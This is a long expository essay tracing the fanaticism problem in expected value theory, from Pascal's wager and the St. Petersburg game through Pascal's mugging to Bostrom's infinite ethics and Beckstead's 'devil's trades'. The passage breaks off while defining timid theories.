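# The fanaticism problem in expected value theory: origins, statement and terminology

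## Expected value and Pascal's wager

Expected value theory ranks uncertain options by adding up the values of their possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If value has no upper limit, then for any sure good, the theory ranks some gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous good above it. Philosophers call this the fanaticism problem. Suppose one option saves one life for certain, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving two billion lives and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves two lives on average, so the theory ranks it higher. The ranking stays the same if the chance shrinks and the payoff grows in proportion, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion lives also saves two on average.

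Philosophers call an option a prospect, or a lottery, when they describe it by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. The expected value of a prospect is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times value:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Expected value theory is the view that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. Hájek and Jackson's survey chapter on the decision theory of Pascal's wager, *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, starts with a small bet. You win $10 if a coin lands heads and lose $1 if it lands tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected value of 0, so you should take it.

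That calculation assumes that each dollar is worth the same to you however many you have. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and those numbers need not rise in proportion to dollars or lives. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) separates expected value theory from expected utility theory on this ground, since utility may be any increasing function of value, including one that flattens out as value grows. A utility function is bounded if no outcome can score above some fixed number, and unbounded otherwise. For example, suppose saving n lives has utility n/(n + 1000), which never reaches 1. Saving one life for certain then has a utility of about 0.001. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives has an expected utility below 0.000000001, so saving the one life is always better. The drawback is that saving a thousand lives already has a utility of 0.5, and no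 outcome can be twice as good as that, however many lives it saves.

A utility scale can be unbounded even if every outcome on it has a finite utility, just as there is no largest whole number even though every whole number is finite. But Pascal's wager, the oldest case in this debate, includes an outcome with infinite utility.

### Pascal's argument

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, put the wager into a few pages of his *Pensées* under the heading "Infinite—nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds three arguments there, and most of the literature is about the third, which rests on expectations. Pascal's text is obscure in places. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, recasts it in modern terms with three premises. The first is that rationality requires you to give a positive probability, p, to God's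 existence. The second is a table of utilities, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers of any size:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

The third is that rationality requires you to choose the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

"Wagering for God" means resolving to believe, because Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will. It is a way of life that fosters belief and lasts until death. Anyone who does not take it up is wagering against, so nobody can abstain. The expected utilities are then:

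Wager for God: (p × ∞) + (1 − p)f₂ = ∞

Wager against God: pf₁ + (1 − p)f₃, which is finite

So one should wager for God whatever the size of p, as long as it is positive. If the prize were finite, halving p would halve what the prize adds to the sum, and for a small enough p the costs would outweigh it. But any positive real number times ∞ is ∞, so the calculation has the same result for someone who thinks God's existence is as likely as not and someone who puts its probability at one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros).

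This breaks continuity, one of the axioms on which decision theorists usually build expected utility. Continuity requires that, for any three options you rank in order, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to you as the middle one. Hájek and Jackson illustrate the failure with salvation, one dollar and nothing. You prefer a gamble between salvation and nothing to the dollar as long as the probability of salvation is positive, however small, but you prefer the dollar when that probability is zero. No probability makes the two equally good. Following the philosopher Edward McClennen, Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, points out that the usual justification for maximizing expected utility is a theorem that assumes continuity, so Pascal cannot use the rule without further argument if he gives salvation infinite utility.

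Most critics before Hájek disputed Pascal's premises. A convinced atheist may give God's existence a probability of zero, and Diderot pointed out that there may be more than one God to consider. Hájek grants all three premises and argues that the conclusion still does not follow.

### Tossing a coin for it

Suppose you toss a fair coin, wager for God if it lands heads and wager against if it lands tails. Decision theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. If p is the probability that God exists, the chance that you wager for God and God exists is ½ × p, and ½ × p × ∞ = ∞. The other terms in the expected utility calculation are finite, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does wagering for God only if a die lands six, or only if your lottery ticket wins next week. Hájek even gives the example of wagering for God only if you see a meteor pass through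 a mountain by quantum tunnelling. All these plans have the same expected utility, so the argument does not single out wagering for God outright.

Richard Jeffrey had already observed that a 0.99 chance of heaven and a 0.01 chance are equally good on this arithmetic, and Antony Duff had extended the point to every course of action. Hájek argues that whatever you do today, even if you spend it drinking beer or practising devil worship, you have some chance of ending up wagering for God. Many philosophers hold that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions, a requirement they call regularity, and your future conversion is not a contradiction. Every act then has infinite expected utility, by the same arithmetic that lets Pascal ignore the size of p, and deliberation has no point. Hájek takes this as a refutation of infinite utilities, at least when decision theorists use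 them in this naive way.

One could object that Pascal's argument is valid but has a false premise, because his table omits the coin toss. Hájek replies that decision theorists normally list only the pure acts and assume that mixtures of them are also available. He concedes, however, that it may matter little whether the argument is called invalid or valid with a false premise, since it is unsound either way.

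Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, thinks the objection overlooks what happens after the toss. Say you roll a die with n sides and will believe only if it lands on 1. If it lands on another number, you are still an atheist or agnostic facing the same choice, so if rolling was rational before, it is rational again. If you keep rolling, then with probability 1 you will roll a 1 after finitely many attempts. Since you can foresee this, Monton argues, you may as well believe now.

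Hájek anticipated something like this in a note, where he says that a losing toss leaves your expectation infinite whatever you do next. Monton answers with the example of a raffle ticket that has a 10% chance of winning $500. It is worth $50 in expectation before the draw and nothing after you lose. But Hájek's note is about the rest of your life, which still contains other routes to belief. Monton concedes as much in his caveats. If you might come to believe without trying, then an ordinary atheist's life arguably has infinite expected utility already, and his argument gives you no reason to try. He also describes a delayed strategy of staying an atheist for fifty years and then believing. Any chance that you will still be alive gives this plan infinite expected utility, and there is no losing toss in the meantime to change that. His reply therefore works against the coin and the die, for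 people who can believe at will, but doesn't answer Hájek's more general point.

### Repairing the wager

George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between acts that offer a chance at the same prize by choosing the one most likely to win it. Under this rule, wagering outright beats the coin toss. The rule is hard to dispute, since nobody would be indifferent between a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance. Hájek also finds it plausible, but points out that it is an extra premise that Pascal never states. Hájek and Jackson add that if the aim is to make wagering as probable as possible, the options are no longer just "wager" and "don't", and it is unclear whether the best one is trying to wager, intending to wager or something else.

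A more thorough repair replaces ∞ with a quantity that shrinks when multiplied by a fraction. Hájek offers four versions. One uses the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. If salvation has the infinite utility ω, the coin toss has roughly half the expected utility of wagering outright, and ω/2 is smaller than ω. Any ordinary positive chance of ω still outweighs every finite good. Another version scores outcomes on two scales, earthly and heavenly, and counts the earthly score only when the heavenly scores are equal. A third compares long-run averages of happiness over endless time.

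The fourth replaces the infinite reward with a large finite one, f. Only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so among those who give God's existence a positive probability there is a smallest one, p_min. (Hájek sets aside infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction.) If f is large enough, it will persuade even the person with that probability. Suppose a life without religion is worth 10 whether or not God exists, and a religious life is worth 0 if God does not exist. Wagering then has the higher expected utility for that person whenever f × p_min is greater than 10. If p_min is one in a million, any reward above ten million is enough. For this audience, the finite reward favours wagering just as an infinite one would, but continuity holds and tossing a coin is worse than wagering outright.

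All four arguments are valid, but Hájek thinks none of them fits Pascal's view that salvation is the best thing there could be. Pascal wrote that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it" and told the person who wins the wager that "you gain all". But ω + 1 is greater than ω, f + 1 is greater than f, and each repaired version allows a reward so great that salvation is negligible by comparison. Hájek therefore poses a dilemma. If the utility of salvation stays the same both when you add to it and when you multiply it by a probability, as ∞ does, the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering. If it changes in both cases, the argument is valid but salvation is no longer the greatest possible good. Pascal needs a utility that stays the same when you add to it but falls when you multiply it by a probability, and Hájek sees no prospect of one.

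This objection is serious for an interpretation of Pascal but weaker against the argument itself, because someone deciding how to live doesn't need the claim that nothing could conceivably be better than heaven. Hájek and Jackson report that several recent defenders of the wager take this line. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers argue that preferring a 0.9 chance of an infinite good to a 0.1 chance of it is far more plausible than the doctrine that salvation is the best thing possible. Sylvia Wenmackers notes that a larger number on a scale need not correspond to any reward.

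Bartha tries to keep the theology as well. He replaces individual utilities with utility ratios, which he defines through preferences. Given a fallback outcome Z, salvation is infinitely good relative to an earthly good B if you would prefer any gamble with a positive chance of salvation, and Z otherwise, to having B for sure. This definition doesn't use the concept of infinity. Bartha then measures every outcome against the best one. Salvation scores 1 and every earthly outcome scores 0, because the differences among earthly goods vanish next to salvation. Wagering outright has an expected score of p, the coin toss p/2 and wagering against 0. Schlesinger's rule follows from this theory, which keeps the standard axioms except continuity. Because salvation has no utility of its own, one cannot add 1 to it.

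This seems to be the best answer to the dilemma as Hájek posed it, and Hájek and Jackson note that Hájek has since used Bartha's theory to rescue the argument's validity. Its drawback, which Bartha states openly, is that calling salvation infinitely good, in his sense, already means preferring any chance of it to any earthly good. Bartha therefore starts from the preference that Pascal's calculation produced as its result. His theory shows that a person with such preferences can be consistent, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt them.

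### Very small chances

The other response is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argues that for any lottery there is some threshold above zero, and a rational agent need not consider outcomes whose probability falls below it. A person whose p is below the threshold may treat it as zero, and zero times ∞ is zero. Part of this principle's appeal comes from Pascal's mugging, a story in which a stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a vast but finite reward.

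Hájek and Jackson are not persuaded that ignoring tiny probabilities disposes of the wager. They borrow a case from Patrick Kaczmarek in which a warlord holds a medicine that could save millions, and will release it if you hand over your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is tiny, yet paying seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the mugger. It is therefore not clear that a threshold alone can separate good long shots from bad ones. Some philosophers would ignore only "far-fetched" possibilities, but this raises other puzzles. Many people also think God's existence is unlikely but not negligibly improbable, so rounding down would not let them dismiss the wager. Hájek and Jackson write that the "verdict is still out" on whether to accept the general preference for long shots at enormous goods.

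It is therefore a little surprising that Wilkinson's short list of people who accept such verdicts includes Hájek, alongside Pascal and Derek Parfit. Wilkinson cites Hájek's article "Unexpected Expectations" (2014), and adds that even these defenders mostly accept the verdicts because they follow from expected value theory. Hájek and Jackson cite the same article for its objections to Smith's principle. Hájek is better described as an opponent of one way of avoiding fanaticism than as an advocate of fanaticism. Refusing to round small probabilities down is a narrower position than welcoming every gamble that results, and in 2003 he thought that infinite utilities of Pascal's kind reduced decision theory to absurdity.

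Later writers took from the wager the idea that it doesn't matter how small a chance is. Pascal's arithmetic combines the claim that any chance of salvation beats any finite good with the claim that all chances of salvation are equally good. The coin toss discredits only the second claim. Schlesinger and Bartha both give up that claim and keep the first, which is the one that looks fanatical.

It is harder to say whether infinity is responsible for that part. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018), Graham Oppy identifies three especially formidable objections to the wager, from mixed strategies, rival gods and infinitesimal probabilities, and observes that all three depend on having ∞ in the calculation. Hájek's finite version shows how much of the problem remains without it. An infinite reward wins at every positive probability, while a reward just above ten million would not persuade someone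 who puts the probability of God's existence at one in a billion. But a reward above ten billion would persuade that person, and on an unbounded scale a larger reward is always available. If the scale is bounded, someone who assigns God's existence a small enough probability can decline whatever Pascal offers.

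## Very large finite stakes: the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In September 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to a colleague about a game of chance in which every prize is finite but the expected winnings are infinite. Bernoulli used a die. Gabriel Cramer replaced it with a coin in 1728, and philosophers have kept the coin. You toss it until it lands heads, and you win $2ⁿ if that happens on the nth toss. That means $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 if the first heads comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds one dollar to the expected value:

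(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows past every finite number, so if each dollar is worth the same to you, under expected value theory you should pay any finite price for a single game. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that you have a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4.

The problem also arises when the game is finite. If the game stops after N tosses and pays nothing when none of them lands heads, its expected value is exactly N dollars. A version with 1,001 tosses therefore has an expected value of $1,001, but someone who pays $1,000 to play will lose money unless the first nine tosses all land tails, which happens about one time in 512. Alan Hájek and Harris Nover use cut-off games like this to argue that the full game is worth any finite price, since it is at least as good as each of them.

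Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying, because no bank could cover the larger prizes. But Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that even a slight chance that the offer is honest has infinite expected value, just as a slight chance of salvation does in Pascal's wager.

### Diminishing utility and Menger's reply

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published the best-known answer in 1738, in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy that gave the game its name. He argued that an extra dollar is worth less to you the richer you are, and proposed that the utility of wealth is its logarithm. If we ignore whatever the player already owns, the expected utility of the game is then

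(½ × ln 2) + (¼ × ln 4) + (⅛ × ln 8) + … = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

which is the utility of a sure $4. Cramer had made a similar suggestion ten years earlier, with square roots instead of logarithms. He had also considered a simpler idea, that beyond ten or twenty million coins more money makes no difference at all.

Logarithms solve Bernoulli's problem only because the prizes grow too slowly. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that faster-growing prizes bring it back. Let the prize for heads on the nth toss be e^(2ⁿ) dollars. Its logarithm is 2ⁿ, so each possible result again adds the same amount:

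2⁻ⁿ × ln(e^(2ⁿ)) = 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1

The first five prizes are about $7, $55, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has also given the example in powers of ten, with the same result.

The method works against any unbounded utility function. However slowly utility rises, for every n there is an outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and you can make that outcome the nth prize. If utility is bounded, no gamble's expected utility can exceed the bound. So only a bounded utility function blocks every game of this kind, which is why Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded functions.

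A bound on value is easier to accept for money than for other goods. A second million dollars does less for you than the first because you have already bought what you wanted most. It is much less obvious that saving a second million lives does less good than saving the first million, or that happy days lose value as they accumulate. Robert Aumann made a related point when he suggested that the prizes might be religious or aesthetic experiences, which cannot be measured in money.

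### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli preferred a different answer, writing in 1714 that we must count cases with a very small probability as zero. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, traces the idea to Nicolaus's uncle James Bernoulli, who called something morally impossible if its probability was too small to matter in practice. Nicolaus thought a run of more than five tosses was morally impossible. If you leave out everything after the fifth toss, the game is worth $5.

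D'Alembert took a similar view, and Buffon proposed a definite threshold in 1777. He observed that a healthy man of fifty-six doesn't worry about dying in the next twenty-four hours, although the mortality tables of the time put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. He concluded that we may disregard any probability of one in 10,000 or less. Under that rule, only the first thirteen tosses count, so the game is worth $13.

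People do seem to behave roughly like this. In Neugebauer's experiments, bids for the game stopped rising once it included prizes with a probability below one in sixteen. But Buffon's argument depends on inferring what people ought to do from what they actually do, which is only weak evidence.

Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), argues that we may ignore tiny probabilities. He reasons that decision theory already tells us to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and that nobody can be required to apply a rule with infinite precision, so there must be some tolerance around zero. Because Smith's rule only gives permission, someone who pays a fortune for the St. Petersburg game hasn't broken it. Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), goes further, arguing that we should ignore tiny probabilities whatever the stakes.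 Otherwise, he argues, people who maximize expected utility will, with high probability, end up needlessly poor and close to death. He calls his rule Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli.

A pack of cards illustrates a problem with any fixed probability threshold. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order 52 cards, and each is equally likely after a good shuffle. Suppose your prize depends on the order. If you ignore every outcome with a probability below one in 10,000, you ignore every possible order, although one of them is certain to happen. Smith replies that his threshold varies from lottery to lottery, so it may be far lower for the cards than for the coin.

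That answers the example, but it leaves open how to choose the threshold in each case. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for choosing it leads either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cibinel also argues that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

### Yudkowsky's question

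*Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, reaches the problem from Solomonoff induction, a theory of evidence that formalizes Occam's razor. On this theory, a hypothesis is as complex as the shortest computer program that describes it is long, and its prior probability halves with every extra bit. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million.

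A short program can describe a gigantic number. Yudkowsky uses a notation in which 3↑3 means 3 to the power of 3, or 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger, but if it lengthens the program by ten bits, the probability falls by a factor of only about a thousand.

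Suppose a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people (Yudkowsky types it as 3^^^^3). You think the story is absurdly unlikely, but the number of lives is so large that multiplying it by your tiny probability hardly changes it. Yudkowsky thought a person would probably laugh at the threat, but he worried about an AI that strictly followed the calculation. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, and asked philosophers for a solution.

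Yudkowsky explained in a follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), that the difficulty doesn't depend on the mugger. To find the expected utility of any act, you have to add up its utility under every hypothesis you consider possible, weighted by probability. If the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink as hypotheses get more complicated, the sum doesn't converge.

### Bostrom's dialogue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the name and simplified the case. In his short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance of that at about one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses again because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay 20,000 livres than 100.

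The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite amount of utility. Pascal has an unbounded utility function that counts happy days of life, and he considers 2,000 such days exactly twice as good as 1,000, so he can't appeal to diminishing utility. He assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, to the mugger having these powers and using them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, which they agree to call 1 util.

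The rest is multiplication. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 1 util, exactly the price of the wallet. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion:

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 utils

After subtracting the value of the wallet, Pascal's expected gain is 99 utils, which the mugger describes as a surplus of nearly 100. Pascal mentions his doubts about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Pascal hands over the wallet.

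Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's number is too small, because he would put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. This complaint seems to miss the clever part of the dialogue, which is that the mugger names his figure only after Pascal has named a probability. If Pascal had said 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days, and the expected value would again have been 100 utils.

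### Does a bigger promise deserve less credence?

In *Counting on numbers*, published alongside Bostrom's dialogue, Baumann (2009) compares the mugging to a game in which one player names a number, then the other does, and the higher number wins. Nobody should agree to go first. Pascal goes first when he states a probability before hearing the promise. Baumann's remedy is to let Pascal's credence depend on the size of the reward, as it already does when the reward is money. If his credence in a promise of x happy days always stays below 1/x, no promise is worth his wallet.

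The obstacle is that the mugger asks about his power to keep *any* promise. Someone who can keep any promise can keep this one, so Pascal's credence that the mugger can keep a particular promise cannot be lower than his credence in the general claim. If magic is real, a larger reward needs no additional mechanism. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes essentially this objection to Baumann.

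Pascal can answer that a huge promise is a sign of lying, so he should lower his credence in the mugger's powers when he hears the figure. That is reasonable, but he needs his credence to keep falling at least as fast as the reward rises, however high it goes, and ordinary suspicion doesn't guarantee that.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue to test the point. Their Pascal gives a promise of x days a 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000) probability of being kept, so the expected reward stays below a millionth of a day for any x. The mugger's boss then says that whenever the mugger would promise x days, another 2ˣ associates are silently promising the same. Pascal had assumed that the mugger would promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ, and the number of associates cancels that factor. The terms in his expected value sum now rise towards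 one millionth instead of shrinking towards zero, so the total grows without limit. He can avoid this by choosing a probability of being kept that falls exponentially with x, but he admits that his only reason for choosing it would be to keep his wallet.

Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* quotes a comment on Yudkowsky's post in which the economist Robin Hanson offered an independent reason. He suggested that what a random person claims to be able to do has little correlation with whether vast numbers of people get hurt. Yudkowsky developed this into what he calls a leverage penalty. Very few of X people can be in a position to decide the fate of all X, so the chance that you are one of them is at most some small number divided by X. When you multiply that chance by X lives, X cancels out. The expected number of lives at stake then depends on how plausible the story is and how good the evidence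 is, however many lives the mugger mentions.

The leverage penalty has a serious drawback, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Even if he tears open the sky to show you his powers after you decline, the penalty requires you to decline again. A prior of one in a googolplex needs roughly a googol bits of evidence to overcome, more than your senses can take in during a lifetime. You would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory, but he could think of nothing better than combining a leverage penalty with a penalty for complexity. The argument also doesn't directly fit Bostrom's version, in which one person receives all the happy days. It would first need to be restated in terms of days instead of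 people.

Pascal might distrust his own probability estimates rather than the mugger. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend asks Pascal to suppose that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and he can't tell them apart. The average chance is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so if he estimates a mugger's chance at 10⁻¹⁶, he should cut that estimate roughly in half. This is enough to make him turn down an offer that looked like a 50% profit, but the original offer of 10¹⁸ days still has an expected value of about 50 utils. More realistic models call for larger corrections, but the corrections are always finite, so a large enough promise can always outweigh them.

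### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal has looked at only one side of the choice. He might also receive 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet, since another stranger in the alley could have the same magical powers and reward him for refusing. Nobody has mentioned this possibility to Pascal, but he has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story. The two possibilities cancel out, so the only remaining consideration is that he will certainly lose his wallet if he hands it over.

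This is the old many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, applied to muggers. Hiller and Hasan distinguish it from ignoring small probabilities. An unlikely outcome can be set aside only if an equal one on the other side offsets it. The slight risk that a car journey worsens climate change still counts, because staying at home doesn't carry a matching risk.

Finite rewards, however, are harder to cancel than infinite ones. Let p be the probability of the reward if Pascal pays and q the probability of the same reward if he refuses. He should keep his wallet only if

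(p − q) × 10¹⁸ < 1

If p is 10⁻¹⁶, q can be at most one percent lower than p. If the mugger promises 10³⁰ days instead, the two probabilities must agree to within one part in 10¹⁴. Yudkowsky had this in mind in 2007 when he wrote that infinities cancel easily because they are all the same size, whereas with finite stakes the slightest remaining difference would decide everything.

The mugger's word might make a difference, since he has made an offer and the imaginary stranger has not. Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with such powers would have little reason to bother with a wallet, so asking for one is evidence against having them. This is a good reason to think that p is small, and perhaps no larger than q, but a weaker reason to think that they are almost exactly equal. If p were even slightly lower than q, then under expected value theory Pascal should refuse, and should also go out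 of his way to refuse muggers. Hiller and Hasan accept that if the two sides did not balance, perhaps he should take the offer.

Their reply also depends on how little Pascal knows about magic. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that we can accept or reject fanaticism without doing the same for muggings. In his case of the warlord and the snow, the odds come from ordinary knowledge of the weather, and there is no matching chance that refusing will release the medicine. He would let Pascal ignore outlandish possibilities such as magic and still take the warlord's bet. That doesn't solve the main problem for anyone troubled by preferring well-understood long shots to sure goods.

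### Infinite prizes, infinite expectations and long shots

Discussions of these cases often run together an infinite prize, an infinite expectation built from finite prizes, and a single finite long shot. They differ in what happens to the expected value when the chance gets smaller:

| | Largest prize | Expected value | Expected value at half the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's wager | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
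| St. Petersburg game | No largest, but all finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Bostrom's mugging | 10¹⁸ happy days | 100 utils, for a wallet worth 1 | 50 utils |

Someone who rejects infinite utilities has an answer to Pascal's wager, but every prize in the St. Petersburg game is finite. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, attribute the game's oddity to the fact that no possible outcome could be worth exactly as much as the game. Limiting the number of tosses removes that oddity but does not make it reasonable to sacrifice so much to play. Pruss (2023) observes that if the full game is worth a decade of torture, so is some version that stops after a fixed number of tosses.

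Bostrom's mugging has one finite prize and one probability, so its expected value is the product of the two. Yudkowsky's post also contains a finite threat of this sort, but his worry about sums that don't converge is closer to the St. Petersburg game, as is the trick with the mugger's boss.

A bounded utility function protects Pascal from the mugger only if his credence in the mugger's promise is low enough. For example, his utility is bounded if it rises in proportion to his happy days up to 10¹⁸ and then stays constant, but he still hands over his wallet.

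## How Bostrom and Beckstead named and defined the problem

Someone who doesn't care infinitely about heaven can decline Pascal's wager without being irrational. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) argues that this response is unavailable to many moral theories. Utilitarians, among others, hold that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, such as the lives in it. On this view, a world with infinitely many good lives, each worth at least some fixed positive amount, contains infinite good regardless of anyone's preferences. The paper went through four preprints, the first in 2003, and the final version has a section called "The fanaticism problem".

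### Infinite worlds and the extended decision rule

Cosmological evidence suggests that the universe is probably infinite. If it contains infinitely many planets, then with probability 1 it also contains infinitely many people, some happy and some miserable. Such a world contains infinite good and infinite bad. One person can add or remove only a finite amount of either, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. So neither feeding the starving nor committing genocide makes the world better or worse. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis and thinks it would refute any theory that implied it.

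As in Pascal's wager, even a small chance that the world is infinite causes the problem. The expected amounts of good and bad are then both infinite for every act, so their difference, ∞ − ∞, has no definite value.

Of the repairs that Bostrom considers, he thinks the extended decision rule stays closest to the spirit of these theories. It starts from the thought that the world might be finite after all. If your choice makes no difference in an infinite world, you may as well do what would be best in a finite one, where feeding the starving is much better than genocide. The full rule has two steps:

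1. For each act, take the probability that the world will contain infinite good and only finite bad if you do it. Subtract the probability that it will contain infinite bad and only finite good. Keep the acts for which this difference is largest.
2. If more than one act is left, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

Suppose act A has a 3% chance of infinite good and a 1% chance of infinite bad, while act B has a 2.5% chance of infinite good and a 0.4% chance of infinite bad. The chance of infinite good exceeds the chance of infinite bad by 2 percentage points for A and 2.1 for B, so B is the better choice.

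The first step extends Schlesinger's rule for breaking ties in Pascal's wager. In a mailing-list post, *Infinite utility*, Bostrom (1998) had already considered choosing the act most likely to lead to eternal bliss. The later rule also includes the chance of an infinitely bad outcome.

### The cost of the rule

Finite goods only matter in the second step, so they can never outweigh even the smallest difference in the first. Bostrom imagines an act that makes infinite good 0.00000000000001% more likely, has no effect on the chance of infinite bad, and is certain to destroy a million human species across the galaxy. The rule requires you to do it, although it will almost certainly do no good. This is infinite-value fanaticism, the claim that any chance of an infinite good is better than any finite good.

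Bostrom thinks the rule also threatens to distort the choices we face now. That makes the verdict harder to accept than odd advice about far-fetched cases, which many people will tolerate from an otherwise good theory. Any coherent, imaginable scenario should presumably have some positive probability, including one in which a god will reward or punish the world infinitely depending on what you do. Someone who followed the rule might have to spend their life on speculation of this kind.

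Bostrom thinks the problem also arises when the stakes are finite. A one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe outweighs everything else at stake if the catastrophe would affect enough people, and in a note he adds an example of a stranger much like his mugger. But infinite stakes make the problem worse, because you can no longer reply that the chance is too small relative to the prize, and the theory may recommend crazier acts.

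One reply is that infinite possibilities cancel out, just as a reward for refusing the mugger might cancel the one he promises. Yudkowsky thought that infinities would cancel easily, but under the extended decision rule their probabilities must also match, and Bostrom points out that they must match exactly. We base these probabilities on hunches, analogies, the opinions of authorities and how simple a hypothesis seems, and it would be almost a miracle if all of these balanced exactly. If they don't, the reply makes the problem worse, because the decision then depends on a slight imbalance that may be no more than a hunch.

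Bostrom has more hope for what he calls an empirical stabilizing assumption. Perhaps the most likely way to achieve infinite good is for our descendants to discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger probably raises the chance of this, and genocide probably lowers it, so following the rule would mean acting roughly as ordinary morality requires. But genocide would then ultimately be wrong because it slightly reduces the chance of an infinite future, which is a strange reason.

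Bostrom is less impressed by the proposal to ignore small probabilities. A threshold high enough to exclude infinite worlds would also exclude nuclear accidents, because the universe is more likely to be infinite than any particular reactor is to melt down. Ignoring infinite worlds whatever their probability would also lead to bad decisions. For example, a research council choosing between a physics project that assumes an infinite universe and a slightly weaker one that assumes a finite universe would fund the weaker project, because it would leave out the cases in which the stronger one is most likely to succeed.

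### The devil's trades

The extended decision rule gives infinite goods priority from the start, so its fanaticism is unsurprising. Beckstead reaches the same result from assumptions about finite goods in his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead and Thomas later revised the relevant chapter and made its definitions more precise in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023).

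You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers you a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%. You make 50,000 trades in an hour and die that night.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
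|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

(The thesis has 10,000 trades at 0.9999 and gives the final chance as about 0.000045. But 0.9999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.37, and the printed figure is the right one for 0.999.)

Every trade looks like a good one, since you accept a tiny extra risk for something vastly better. Yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas use the case to define two kinds of theory:

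- **Timid:** However strictly you define a slight drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no increase in the payoff can make up for.
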